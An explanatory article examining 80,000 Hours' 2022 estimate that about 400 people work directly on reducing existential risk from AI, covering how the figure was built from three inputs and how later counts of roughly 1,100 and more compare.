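# 80,000 Hours' estimate of how many people work on AI existential risk

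## What 80,000 Hours set out to count, and why

In December 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Benjamin Hilton, then a research analyst there, made the estimate and explained it a month later in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). He estimated that about three quarters of the 400 worked on technical AI safety, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave safely. The others worked on AI governance and strategy, which covers research, policy work and advocacy on how companies and governments develop and control AI. The figure is now out of date. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), also written for 80,000 Hours, puts the number of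 people focused on the most important challenges from AI at a few thousand.

Hilton uses "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity", and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The term does not cover other harms from AI, such as discrimination by hiring software or crashes by driverless cars.

Hilton wrote "people" in his headline, but he was trying to estimate full-time equivalents (FTE), the unit he used in his note on method. One FTE is one person's full working time. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gives the example of two part-time researchers who each work 20 hours a week and together make one FTE. So 400 FTE could involve many more than 400 individuals.

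A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true number. Hilton had no random sample from which to compute one, so his interval expresses his own uncertainty. It is lopsided, running from half his estimate to two and a half times his estimate.

80,000 Hours publishes "problem profiles", long articles that assess how pressing a world problem is and suggest how readers might spend their careers on it. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022) announced the charity's longest profile so far on 29 August 2022. Hilton had earlier worked for the UK government and done some research in economics and physics. The profile mostly gave his own views, though he reported that the charity's website director and chief executive broadly agreed with the conclusions.

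80,000 Hours rated the problem on scale, neglectedness and solvability. For scale, Hilton roughly guessed a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, and noted that some experts put it at 0.5% and others far above 50%. He thought the problem was moderately tractable. For neglectedness, he wrote that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks in 2020, against billions on making AI more capable. He estimated at the time that only about 300 people were working directly on the problem.

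The fewer resources a problem receives, the more neglected it is. Neglectedness matters to someone choosing a career because returns diminish as more people work on a problem, so an extra worker should achieve more where there are few. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, 80,000 Hours' earlier profile of the same problem, Robert Wiblin (2017) argued that so little work had been done that newcomers could still make the easiest and most useful discoveries. Resources can be measured in workers or money, and at first 80,000 Hours used only money. Its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) called the problem neglected, citing total research funding of well under $10 million a year. A year later, Wiblin gave both a budget, $9 million for 2017, and a headcount.

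### Who counted as working directly

Hilton used strict criteria, counting only people who did direct work, meaning work aimed at reducing existential risk from AI.

He left out people still in training, so the 400 excludes anyone learning machine learning to prepare for a career in AI safety, however committed they are. But McAleese's own count included people on research training programmes and postgraduates studying AI safety.

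Hilton also left out machine learning engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but have some other main purpose. According to his note on method for 80,000 Hours, he counted researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on safety research or on strategy and governance. He admitted that the boundary between these groups was uncertain.

Hilton also excluded work that helps only indirectly, though he accepted that a lot of wider work on AI safety and AI ethics seems relevant to existential risk. In the discussion under the 2022 profile, he told a reader that he would not count the time he had spent writing it, or the time of anyone else at 80,000 Hours. This is a little inconsistent with the headline estimate, which does count advocacy. The estimate includes a campaigner who presses a government to regulate AI but not a writer who persuades fifty people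 to become safety researchers.

Hilton estimated support staff separately. He thought about 800 people worked in "complementary roles", such as operations at a safety organisation, but his 90% interval was very wide, from 2 to 2,357.

A researcher at an AI company who works full time on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer, counts as one technical FTE if the aim is to detect dangerous behaviour in powerful future systems. A researcher who spends half the week debugging a product instead counts as half an FTE. The engineer who trained the network is not counted, although the research would be impossible without that work. Interpretability is hard to classify because it also has commercial uses. One reader of the profile argued that companies more or less need it before they can deploy powerful models. When Hilton described the judgement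 calls behind his first figure, his example was whether a research agenda seemed to be "about AI safety in particular". That test depends on the declared purpose of the research rather than its technique.

Academics who work on robustness are harder to place. A robust system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when someone has tampered with them. The estimate leaves out a professor who wants driverless cars to read damaged road signs, but it includes a colleague who studies the same mathematics for fear that a very capable system will fail dangerously in an unfamiliar situation, at least for the hours spent on that question. The two might publish nearly identical papers. A commenter on the copy of the 80,000 Hours announcement on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, objected that the phrase "directly working" discounts many researchers whose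 work is technically indistinguishable from that of the people who count. The commenter added that there was little consensus on which research reduces existential risk at all, and that telling sympathetic AI researchers they do not count might put them off.

Hilton left out ethics researchers, such as someone who measures whether hiring software discriminates against women. That work addresses a real harm from AI, and its findings may well help to hold developers to account later, but it bears on existential risk indirectly at best. He argued that lots of biosecurity policy work bears on both ordinary and existential pandemics, whereas lots of work on the lesser risks of AI has little bearing on the existential ones. An ethics researcher could fairly dispute that, and anyone who does would count more than 400 people.

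Hilton believed that ambiguities of this kind mattered much less than errors in the data. That is plausible for operations staff, the example he gave, but less convincing for academics, because the choice of boundary can include or exclude whole research groups.

### Counts made before Hilton's

Others had estimated the number before Hilton. McAleese collected several of these earlier figures, mostly from forum posts and talks, and Wiblin's 2017 count is another. Benjamin Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, gave two figures in a 2022 Twitter thread, one of them for 2017.

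| Year | Source | Whom it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wiblin | People working directly on making AI safe | Fewer than 100 |
| 2017 | Todd, writing in 2022 | AI safety researchers | About 30 |
| 2020 | Vox | Full-time technical AI safety workers | About 50 |
| 2021 | A presentation | Full-time technical alignment workers | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | A post on the EA Forum | Full-time technical safety researchers | 100 to 200 |
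| 2022 | A post on LessWrong | Full-time technical safety workers | About 150 |
| 2022 | Todd | Researchers in about ten safety groups | About 100 |

McAleese dates Vox's figure of 50 to 2020, but Vox first published the article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, in December 2018, and the EA Handbook (2020) still recommended it two years later. The figure may therefore predate 2020.

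The rows also don't form a series. "Fewer than 100" is a ceiling, so Wiblin's figure is compatible with Todd's 30 for the same year. Wiblin's profile counted strategy research as part of the work, while most of the later figures cover only technical researchers. Todd got his figure of 100 by mental arithmetic, from ten groups of about ten people each. The figures do share an order of magnitude, and McAleese wrote in 2022 that the generally accepted order of magnitude was 100 full-time researchers.

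Most of these counts cover technical work, so it is fairest to compare them with the technical part of Hilton's. His original estimate included about 200 technical people (two thirds of 300), which was at the top of the range of other estimates in 2022. His revised estimate included about 300 (three quarters of 400), which is higher than any figure in the table but about the same as the total McAleese reached by going through organisations one at a time.

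Another figure in McAleese's list, however, is higher than Hilton's. It covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and within which 80,000 Hours developed. About 450 of the movement's roughly 2,000 highly engaged members were working on AI safety in 2021, about 50% more than Hilton's first estimate for the whole world a year later. McAleese does not say what "working on" meant here. If it covered trainees, support staff and people who write about the subject, Hilton's exclusions could account for the gap.

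### From 300 to 400

Hilton spent three or four hours on his first estimate, the August 2022 figure of 300 people. He used AI Watch, a database of organisations in the field and the people at them, and guessed what share of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on existential risk. About two thirds of the estimated total did technical work. His 90% interval, which McAleese repeats, ran from 100 to 1,500.

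Readers found the number surprisingly low. One asked why only 300 people were working on a cause that had been a top priority for effective altruists for most of a decade. Hilton pointed to his strict definitions and to the field's youth. The field had barely existed ten years earlier, so there were few senior people to train newcomers.

On 19 December 2022 he replaced the 300 with 400. The new figure took about two days and combined three estimates, one of them from a new pass through AI Watch. He announced it on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, on 17 January 2023, and on LessWrong a day later. The upper end of the interval was now five times the lower end, down from fifteen times.

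The estimate rose from 300 to 400 in the four months between autumn and the new year because the method changed, not because the field had grown by a third. Hilton, writing for 80,000 Hours, described the change as a "(hopefully!) improved estimate" rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. The figures are consistent with this, since each lies well inside the other's interval. As far as the rounded shares show, the whole increase was in technical work, which went from about 200 people to about 300, while governance and strategy stayed at about 100.

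Hilton also gave three reasons for stopping after two days. A change from 300 to 400 is proportionally large, but he thought the field was highly neglected at either size, so the difference was unlikely to change anyone's decision. More work would not easily have removed the errors in the data. A longer study would also have needed the same judgements about whom to count. He wanted a number that was truthful "across a distribution of plausible definitions", so he widened the interval to reflect his doubts about his own rules for whom to include. The range of 200 to 1,000 therefore covers uncertainty about both how many people were doing a given kind of work and which kinds of work belong in the count.

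*Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), the profile that replaced Hilton's, still uses the older figure. It gives the charity's 2022 estimate as about 300 people working on "catastrophic" risks from AI, a looser description of the work than Hilton's. Hilton had withdrawn that number more than two years earlier. The profile compares it with a 2025 count of 1,100 to show that the field has grown, so the comparison starts a quarter below Hilton's final estimate.

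## How the figure of 400 was calculated

Hilton made three estimates and averaged them. The first again used AI Watch, the database behind his earlier figure of 300. The second adapted a model from *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), in which Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, estimated how much academic research bears on AI safety. The third was a lightly edited version of McAleese's count of researchers at each organisation. For each estimate, Hilton treated technical work and governance separately and gave a mean and a 90% interval for both. The bottom row and the two right-hand columns follow from his numbers.

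| Input | Technical FTE | Governance and strategy FTE | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 | 56% |
| Leech's method | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 | 85% |
| McAleese's count | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 | 77% |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |

The totals from AI Watch and McAleese differ by one person, partly by luck. Hilton's count from AI Watch has nearly twice as many governance workers as McAleese's but about a quarter fewer technical workers, and these differences almost cancel out. Leech's method gives about twice the total of either, and almost all of the extra people are in technical work.

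### AI Watch

Issa Rice began developing AI Watch in October 2017. Rice and a few contributors enter the data by hand. According to the instructions in AI Watch's code repository, they collect it from organisations' team pages, archived copies of those pages, LinkedIn profiles, blog posts and Facebook.

Rice writes that there are "no firm criteria for inclusion" in the list and that a couple of blog posts with something original about AI risk can be enough. Rice also includes office managers and other general staff. For organisations that work on several global risks or are trying to build very capable AI, Rice tries to list only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone if those people can't be identified. These choices make the list too long for Hilton's purpose, although Rice says that the site also lacks many individual researchers and interns.

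For each organisation, Hilton looked at how many staff AI Watch listed in total, how many it listed for 2022 and how many were researchers, and then judged how many FTE did direct work. He could not simply add up the names, partly because Rice had left many start and end dates blank, as they are hard to find. Someone who left the field in 2019 still looks like a current worker if nobody recorded the departure, and a person who moved between organisations can appear at both. The repository describes some checks for duplicates, such as a search for two people with the same surname (an "Alex" and an "Alexander", say), but they only compare people within a single organisation, so they would miss a person who changed employer.

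Other people who used the database had doubts about it. Leech found 778 people in it in 2020, many of them inactive or working on existential risk in general, and noted that its last big update had been in 2018. In 2022 a commenter on McAleese's post called the database "very bad" after failing to find several well-known researchers and four organisations in it: Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Leaving out those four organisations would have had little effect on the total Hilton got from AI Watch, since McAleese's own table gives them 26 researchers between them, less than a tenth of that total.

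Hilton recognised that his estimates from AI Watch could be too low because of missing organisations, or too high because of double counting and people who had left. The upper end of each interval is about seven times the lower end.

### Leech's model of academia

Leech thought that the usual counts of AI safety workers missed academics whose ordinary research helps to make AI safe. To include them, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* combines a list of organisations with a top-down model, which starts from a large population and multiplies it by the share judged relevant. The population is academic computer scientists who work on AI, and Leech put it at 84,000 to 103,000. The relevant share is:

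SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the share of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety, meaning the control of AI systems far more capable than today's.
- C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, or making systems able to do more.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, or making existing systems safe.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work.
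- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

The first product covers research meant to improve AI's abilities that also happens to help with safety. Leech's example is robustness, since a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe. The second product covers research on short-term safety. Both products count only the part that carries over to long-term safety, so SL appears in each, and doubling SL doubles the answer.

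As an example with invented inputs, not Leech's, suppose that 80% of academic AI work is on capabilities and 2% is on short-term safety, that 1% of the capabilities work is also short-term safety work, and that 10% of short-term safety work helps in the long term. Then SR = (0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0028, or 0.28%, which is 252 people in a field of 90,000 academics. If 5% of capabilities work is also short-term safety work, rather than 1%, SR rises to 0.6% and the number of people to 540. It would be hard to show that 1% is the correct figure rather than 5%.

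Leech admitted that none of the inputs was obvious. Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular estimates, and wrote in a later comment on the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". Leech assumed that a unit of the academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which lowers the estimate of what the work achieves but not of how many people do it. The model leaves out industry, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academia.

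Leech counts work by its relevance, but Hilton defines direct work by its purpose, so he had to adjust Leech's shares to fit his definition before using the model. He also split Leech's organisations into technical and governance groups, and added a similar estimate for academics outside computer science. His technical interval for this input, 125 to 1,848, is by far the widest of the six. That seems right, since a small change in one guessed percentage can add or remove hundreds of people.

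### McAleese's list of organisations

McAleese listed organisations, estimated how many full-time researchers each one had, and added up the estimates. He gave most trust to web pages that named an organisation's researchers, followed by people who worked there, the bylines on safety papers and posts, and finally LinkedIn's staff figures. He published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* in September 2022, and readers soon started to correct individual rows.

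| Organisation | First estimate | Final estimate | Final range | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (technical) | 30 | 25 | 5 to 50 | McAleese doubted that everyone on its website worked there full time |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (technical) | 15 | 10 | 5 to 20 | Its website listed one leader and nine research staff |
| Epoch AI (non-technical) | 10 | 4 | 2 to 10 | One reader had heard about three; another thought at least five |
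| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (non-technical) | 10 | 4 | 3 to 10 | Many of its fellows worked mainly elsewhere |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (non-technical) | 10 | Removed | None | It seemed to have no full-time researchers |
| Rethink Priorities (non-technical) | Not listed | 8 | 5 to 10 | A reader pointed out its AI governance team |

The most important correction was to the count of people who write on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. McAleese had counted them as a separate group, but a reader noticed that several of the top authors were already counted under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there in about the previous six months, kept the roughly 80 people who did not belong to any other row, and called them "Other". "Other" is the largest row in the technical table, with 80 of the 277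 researchers and a range of 15 to 150.

The non-technical table was less reliable. One reader went through several organisations and argued that the total should be about 55 instead of 93. McAleese accepted many of the corrections but also added new rows, and ended up with a total of 86. He kept ten people for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, although the reader had heard from a good source that well under ten of its researchers focused on safety. If the reader's total was right, Hilton's result would change only a little, because using 55 instead of 81 lowers his governance figure from 107 to 94.

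McAleese calculated a 95% interval of 99 to 558 technical researchers by adding up the lower bounds in all 22 rows, and then the upper bounds. This makes the interval too wide unless every row is wrong in the same direction. If the errors in the rows were independent, the interval would be more like 200 to 375.

Hilton made what he called minor changes to McAleese's categories, which lowered the technical count from 277 to 267 and the non-technical count from 86 to 81. Hilton's rules exclude the trainees in McAleese's "Other" row, but he probably still counted most of them, because the technical total fell by only ten. McAleese kept the same basic method for his later count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025).

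### Combining the three estimates

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, which is the cube root of their product. For technical work, 196 × 580 × 267 is about 30.4 million, and its cube root is about 312. For governance, 151 × 100 × 81 is about 1.2 million, and its cube root is about 107. The two add up to 419, of which 74% is technical. These match the published figures of "around 400" and "about three quarters".

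The arithmetic mean of the same numbers is about 458. It is higher almost entirely because of Leech's 580, since a geometric mean gives less weight to one very high estimate. For example, the arithmetic mean of 100 and 400 is 250, but their geometric mean is 200, which is twice the lower estimate and half the higher one. A geometric mean suits guesses like these, which are about as likely to be double the true number as half of it.

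Leaving out Leech's method would lower the total to about 340, while leaving out McAleese's count would raise it to about 460 and leaving out AI Watch would raise it to about 480. So the figure depends more on whether the academic model is included than on the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean. The technical share is less certain than "three quarters" suggests, since it ranges from 56% to 85% across the inputs.

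### How wide the interval should be

To combine the intervals, Hilton assumed that each estimate had an approximately lognormal distribution. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. This distribution suits a headcount because it excludes negative values and has a long tail of high ones, and the true number might well be double the best guess.

The width of the combined interval also depends on whether the three estimates tend to be wrong together. Hilton does not state his assumption about this in his note, but the two extremes can be calculated from his published intervals. The calculation below is a check on his result, not his method.

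On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of an interval is the square root of the product of its two ends. The geometric means of these midpoints are 288 for technical work and 109 for governance, which add up to 397, close to 400. A 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the standard deviation of each estimate's logarithm is ln(upper ÷ lower) ÷ 3.29. For technical work, the standard deviations are 0.59 for AI Watch, 0.82 for Leech's method and 0.49 for McAleese's count.

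If the errors are all independent, they partly cancel. The standard deviation for the combined technical estimate is then √(0.59² + 0.82² + 0.49²) ÷ 3, or about 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.31 for governance, and adding the technical and governance estimates gives an interval of roughly 250 to 650 people in total.

If the errors are fully correlated, they don't cancel out, and the estimates are either all at their lower ends or all at their upper ends. The geometric means of the lower ends are about 101 for technical work and 45 for governance, for a total of roughly 150. The geometric means of the upper ends are about 818 and 265, for a total of roughly 1,080.

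The upper end of Hilton's published interval, 200 to 1,000, is five times the lower end. The ratio would be 2.6 if the errors were independent and about seven if they were fully correlated, so his interval is nearer to the fully correlated case. Some of the width may come from his wanting to allow for other reasonable definitions of direct work, but a wide interval is also justified because the inputs overlap a lot.

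Leech's list, McAleese's table and AI Watch cover many of the same organisations. Leech and McAleese both include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and AI Watch aims to cover the main AI safety organisations. Leech and McAleese also both used authors on the Alignment Forum to find people outside the best-known groups. Before making their own lists, Leech consulted AI Watch and McAleese looked at Hilton's figure of 300, which came from AI Watch.

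So the agreement between AI Watch (347) and McAleese (348) is weaker evidence than it would be if the two counts were independent. Both could miss a researcher who works for a little-known company and never posts on these forums. Leech's academic model is the least exposed to this problem because it does not depend on knowing researchers' names, but it also involves the most guesswork.

### Complementary roles

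Hilton used only AI Watch for his estimate of complementary roles, such as operations work. He chose relevant organisations with enough data, calculated the ratio of researchers to staff at each in 2022, and averaged the ratios. He then applied the average to his estimates of staff numbers. This gave a mean of 770 FTE, which he rounded to 800.

The 90% interval of 2 to 2,357 rules out very little. McAleese found two support staff at AI Impacts, a small research group, so the lower end would mean there were none anywhere else. The upper end would mean almost six support workers for every direct worker. The lower end may come from Hilton's assumption that the ratio was normally distributed, since a wide normal distribution includes ratios that imply almost no support staff. The mean also depends on AI Watch's record of who is a researcher, and Rice sometimes added an organisation's whole staff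 when the safety workers were hard to identify.

### Whether more work would have helped

Hilton described his figure of 400 as a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies or adds several guesses. He expected that he had misjudged some organisations and made some arithmetic mistakes, but hoped these errors would roughly cancel out. He thought the errors in his method were small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Unrelated errors may roughly cancel out, but leaving out people who appear on none of the lists only makes the estimate too low.

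For the organisation lists, the numbers mostly support his argument that more work would not have affected anyone's decisions. Adding the four organisations that the commenter could not find in AI Watch, or accepting the lower count of governance researchers, would change the final total by a few per cent.

The estimate for academics is less certain. Including or excluding Leech's method changes the total by about 80 people, and Hilton's own interval for its technical part covers more than 1,700. Looking up more staff pages would not have reduced this uncertainty. Asking a random sample of AI academics what their research was for might have, but that would have taken much longer than two days, and Hilton would still have had to decide which answers counted.

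## Later counts and what they say about growth

McAleese repeated his organisation count in September 2025, a little under three years after Hilton's estimate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 600 FTE in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, or 1,100 in all. He changed what he counted between 2022 and 2025, so only part of the increase is growth.

He posted the count on two forums with slightly different totals. The LessWrong version has 604 technical FTE at 67 active organisations and 500 non-technical FTE at 49. The EA Forum version has 620 technical FTE at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTE at 45.

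### How McAleese reached 1,100

McAleese looked for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results, and then visited their websites himself. He estimated the staff at each one from much the same evidence as in 2022, and called these estimates intuitive guesses. Where only some of the staff worked on AI safety, he also guessed the fraction. In 2022 he gave a range for every row, but in 2025 he gave only single numbers, so the 1,100 has no range.

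Readers soon found errors. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, was in the technical list twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese said this was a mistake and that he would remove the duplicate, which would lower the total by 10 or 40 FTE, depending on which row he removed.

A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected to the centre being listed with 25 FTE in the non-technical count. The centre covers a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics, and the researcher thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to governing very powerful AI. Other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, probably had the same problem. McAleese offered to lower the figure. He had given the centre 4 FTE in 2022, so its entry rose by 21 between the two counts. If only a quarter of the 25 FTE were included, it would have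 risen by about 2.

Most of the other critics thought McAleese had counted too few people. A reader who works on technical safety at a university argued that the count really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Some academics work almost entirely on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who identifies as a language model researcher and divides the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He had left such people out, but said he might add an "other" category for them. His 2022 count had a similar category, with 80 people in it, so the newer list is narrower in this respect.

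The EA Forum version of McAleese's count includes 14 active university groups, with about 125 FTE in total. But Hilton's version of Leech's academic model gave an estimate of 580 FTE for technical work in 2022, nearly as many as McAleese found worldwide in 2025. If that model was even roughly right, his count leaves out most of the relevant academics.

The same critic suggested looking for missing organisations among Chinese research institutes. The EA Forum lists include five Chinese organisations, with 45 FTE, or about 4% of the total. Another reader thought dozens of organisations were missing and named some. McAleese had not come across them and said he would work on adding them.

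### Safety staff at companies and in government

The numbers for AI companies look low. The EA Forum version lists 40 technical FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised that the first two were so small, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had based his estimates on the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that he might have underestimated these fast-growing companies, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. His non-technical list gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind 10 FTE each and doesn't list Anthropic.

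A count from 2026 is much higher. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading AI companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her total as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. The xAI figure is consistent with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded assessment of AI companies, which found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

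McAleese counts 105 FTE at these companies across his two lists, so replacing his figures with Olson's would add about 270 people and bring his total to nearly 1,400, but that probably adds too many. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", which can cover staff who deal with abusive users as well as people who study how to control future systems. McAleese counts 25 FTE at OpenAI, an eighth of Olson's figure, and six months of hiring can't explain a difference that large. He probably missed some people, but much of the difference likely comes from a broader idea of safety work.

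Governments have also hired safety staff since Hilton's estimate. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, opened in 2023 and has 75 FTE across McAleese's two lists. The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI law, has 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is on neither list, had roughly 30 staff in December 2025, when the government planned to double that number, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). These bodies deal with AI safety in general, so some of their staff would fall outside Hilton's definition of direct work.

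### Estimates in the thousands

Qureshi's estimate of "a few thousand people" covers those who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all intellectual work. McAleese's count of 1,100 may be too low because it is missing academics and its figures for companies are low. Qureshi thinks it might be an undercount because McAleese included only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations, but this is a weaker reason, since McAleese's list also includes the AI Now Institute and the European AI Office.

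Qureshi also has a broader set of problems in mind than Hilton did. They include humans losing control of AI, small groups using AI to seize power, and the welfare of digital beings. The estimate is of people rather than FTE, and Qureshi gives no method or interval for it. It is a reasonable guess at the present size of the field, but comparing it with Hilton's 400 would greatly exaggerate the growth.

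Todd, whose own figure for 2022 was about 100 researchers, now also puts the number in the thousands. When a reader of his newsletter asked whether anyone had analysed how many people work on each of the main risks from AI, he replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting events, but that nobody had published them. From his knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people were working on misalignment, the problem of AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. If that means at least 2,000 people, McAleese's total for all the risks together is too low by almost half, unless many of the 2,000 work on misalignment part time.

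Training programmes also suggest that more than 1,100 people work in the field. In a research fellowship, a newcomer typically spends a few months on a project, mentored by an experienced researcher. An estimate from spring 2026 is that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026.

Someone who spends three months on a fellowship and the rest of the year at university provides a quarter of an FTE, so 2,250 such fellows would provide about 560 FTE. Hilton would not have counted them at all, because fellows are still in training. Some may also complete two programmes in a year, or already have a job in the field, and others will leave the field. MATS is one of the most prestigious programmes, and about 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The share is probably lower for short or remote fellowships.

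If half of this year's fellows moved straight into full-time safety jobs, a field of 1,100 would double within a year, but there is little sign of growth that fast. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by someone who runs an AI safety organisation, reports that applications for MATS fellowships were rising 1.8-fold a year but the number of working researchers only 1.25-fold. Employers mostly want senior people who need little supervision, so many fellows may not find a job. The field may also be considerably larger than 1,100 and able to absorb more of them.

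| Date | Whom it covers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | FTE in direct work | Hilton's average of three estimates | About 400 |
| Early 2024 | People working on AI safety | McAleese's 2022 total, extended at 28% a year | About 580 |
| September 2025 | Technical and non-technical FTE | McAleese's organisation count | About 1,100 |
| March 2026 | Full-time safety staff at four AI companies | Olson's rough estimate | About 373 |
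| Spring 2026 | People finishing AI safety fellowships in 2026 | Projection for the year | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| 2026 | People focused on the most important risks from AGI | Qureshi's judgement | A few thousand |
| No date | People working on misalignment | Todd's knowledge of the organisations | Thousands |

### Why the growth rates disagree

An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years implies compound growth of 40% a year, at which the field would double about every two years. McAleese also fitted a curve to his data, which shows technical FTE growing by only 21% a year and doubling about every three and a half years.

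The 40% growth rate rests on an awkward comparison, because Hilton's 400 included an academic model and McAleese's 1,100 came only from a list of organisations. McAleese's own 2022 total of 363 is a better starting point, and gives a higher rate of 45%. But he included more organisations in his second count, so part of that apparent growth comes from organisations he had previously overlooked.

The fitted rate, by contrast, understates growth, because it relies on staff numbers that are too high for earlier years. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its 2025 headcount from the year it was founded, rather than finding out how many people it employed each year. Google DeepMind dates from 2010 and has 30 technical FTE in the 2025 list, so the model gives it 30 in 2010 as well.

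A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research. The model's figure is about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. For 2016, the organisations in the EA Forum version add up to 108 FTE, while McAleese's 2022 model, in which each organisation started with one FTE and grew steadily, had fewer than 50. Growth from 108 FTE in 2016 to 620 in 2025 is 21% a year, the same as the fitted rate, but growth from 50 would be 32% a year.

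Adding older organisations to the list lowers the fitted growth rate further. If McAleese finds a group founded in 2016, the model adds its current staff count to every year since then, which raises the early totals by a larger percentage than the recent ones.

For non-technical work, McAleese fitted a straight line and described the growth as approximately 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so percentage growth falls over time and 30% can only be an average. He also noted that over 300 researchers on Google Scholar now use the tag "AI governance", up from 45 in 2022. This suggests that governance research has grown a lot, though researchers can add a tag without changing what they study.

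### What the revisions imply

One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up, and argued that he must be undercounting now, because if each new survey finds people who had already been working on safety for years, the latest one has probably missed some too. Based on the past revisions, the reader thought the true figure for 2025 was 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's 600 technical FTE, or 900 to 1,200.

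McAleese said he revised the figures because he had added organisations and had switched to assuming constant staff. Only the added organisations support the reader's argument. The switch inflates the counts for past years but isn't evidence that the current count misses anyone, so the estimate of 50 to 100% is probably too high for the organisations he set out to count. The estimate doesn't cover academics who belong to no such organisation.

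McAleese also compared his new count with his old forecast. The 2022 model had technical FTE growing at 28% a year and predicted 484 for 2025. He counted 604 in the LessWrong version, so the prediction was 20% too low. Most of the error came from the starting point. Reaching 484 in 2025 at 28% annual growth implies about 230 in 2022, but McAleese had counted 277 that year. Starting from 277, the same growth rate gives about 580 for 2025, close to 604. This is only weak support for the 28% rate, because the 604 comes from a longer list.

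### How much of the increase is real

The founding dates in McAleese's tables help to separate new organisations from older ones that Hilton missed. In the EA Forum version, organisations that started in 2023 or later, after Hilton's 2022 count, have 243 technical and 195 non-technical FTE, or 438 together. They include the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own.

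The other 671 FTE work at organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted 363 people. The difference of about 300 must be some mixture of later hiring and people he missed or excluded in 2022.

| Assumption about the extra 300 | Field in 2022 | Field in 2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All were already there in 2022 | 696 | 1,109 | 17% |
| Left out of both years | 363 | 801 | 30% |
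| All joined after 2022 | 363 | 1,109 | 45% |

The 696 includes 25 FTE at organisations that have since closed. Both extremes are unlikely, because the first would mean that no older organisation had a net increase in staff in three years, and the last would mean that McAleese's 2022 list was complete.

The technical counts are better evidence of growth than the non-technical ones. Technical work rose from 277 to 620 FTE, and new organisations account for 243 of the 343 FTE added. Non-technical work rose from 86 to 489 FTE, or 79% a year, but more than half of that increase is at organisations that already existed in 2022. A broader view of what counts as relevant work can produce such a rise, as at the Leverhulme Centre.

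However, new organisations do not always bring new people. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000, but the non-technical list includes its advocacy staff as an organisation founded in 2024. Correcting for such cases would lower the 30% somewhat.

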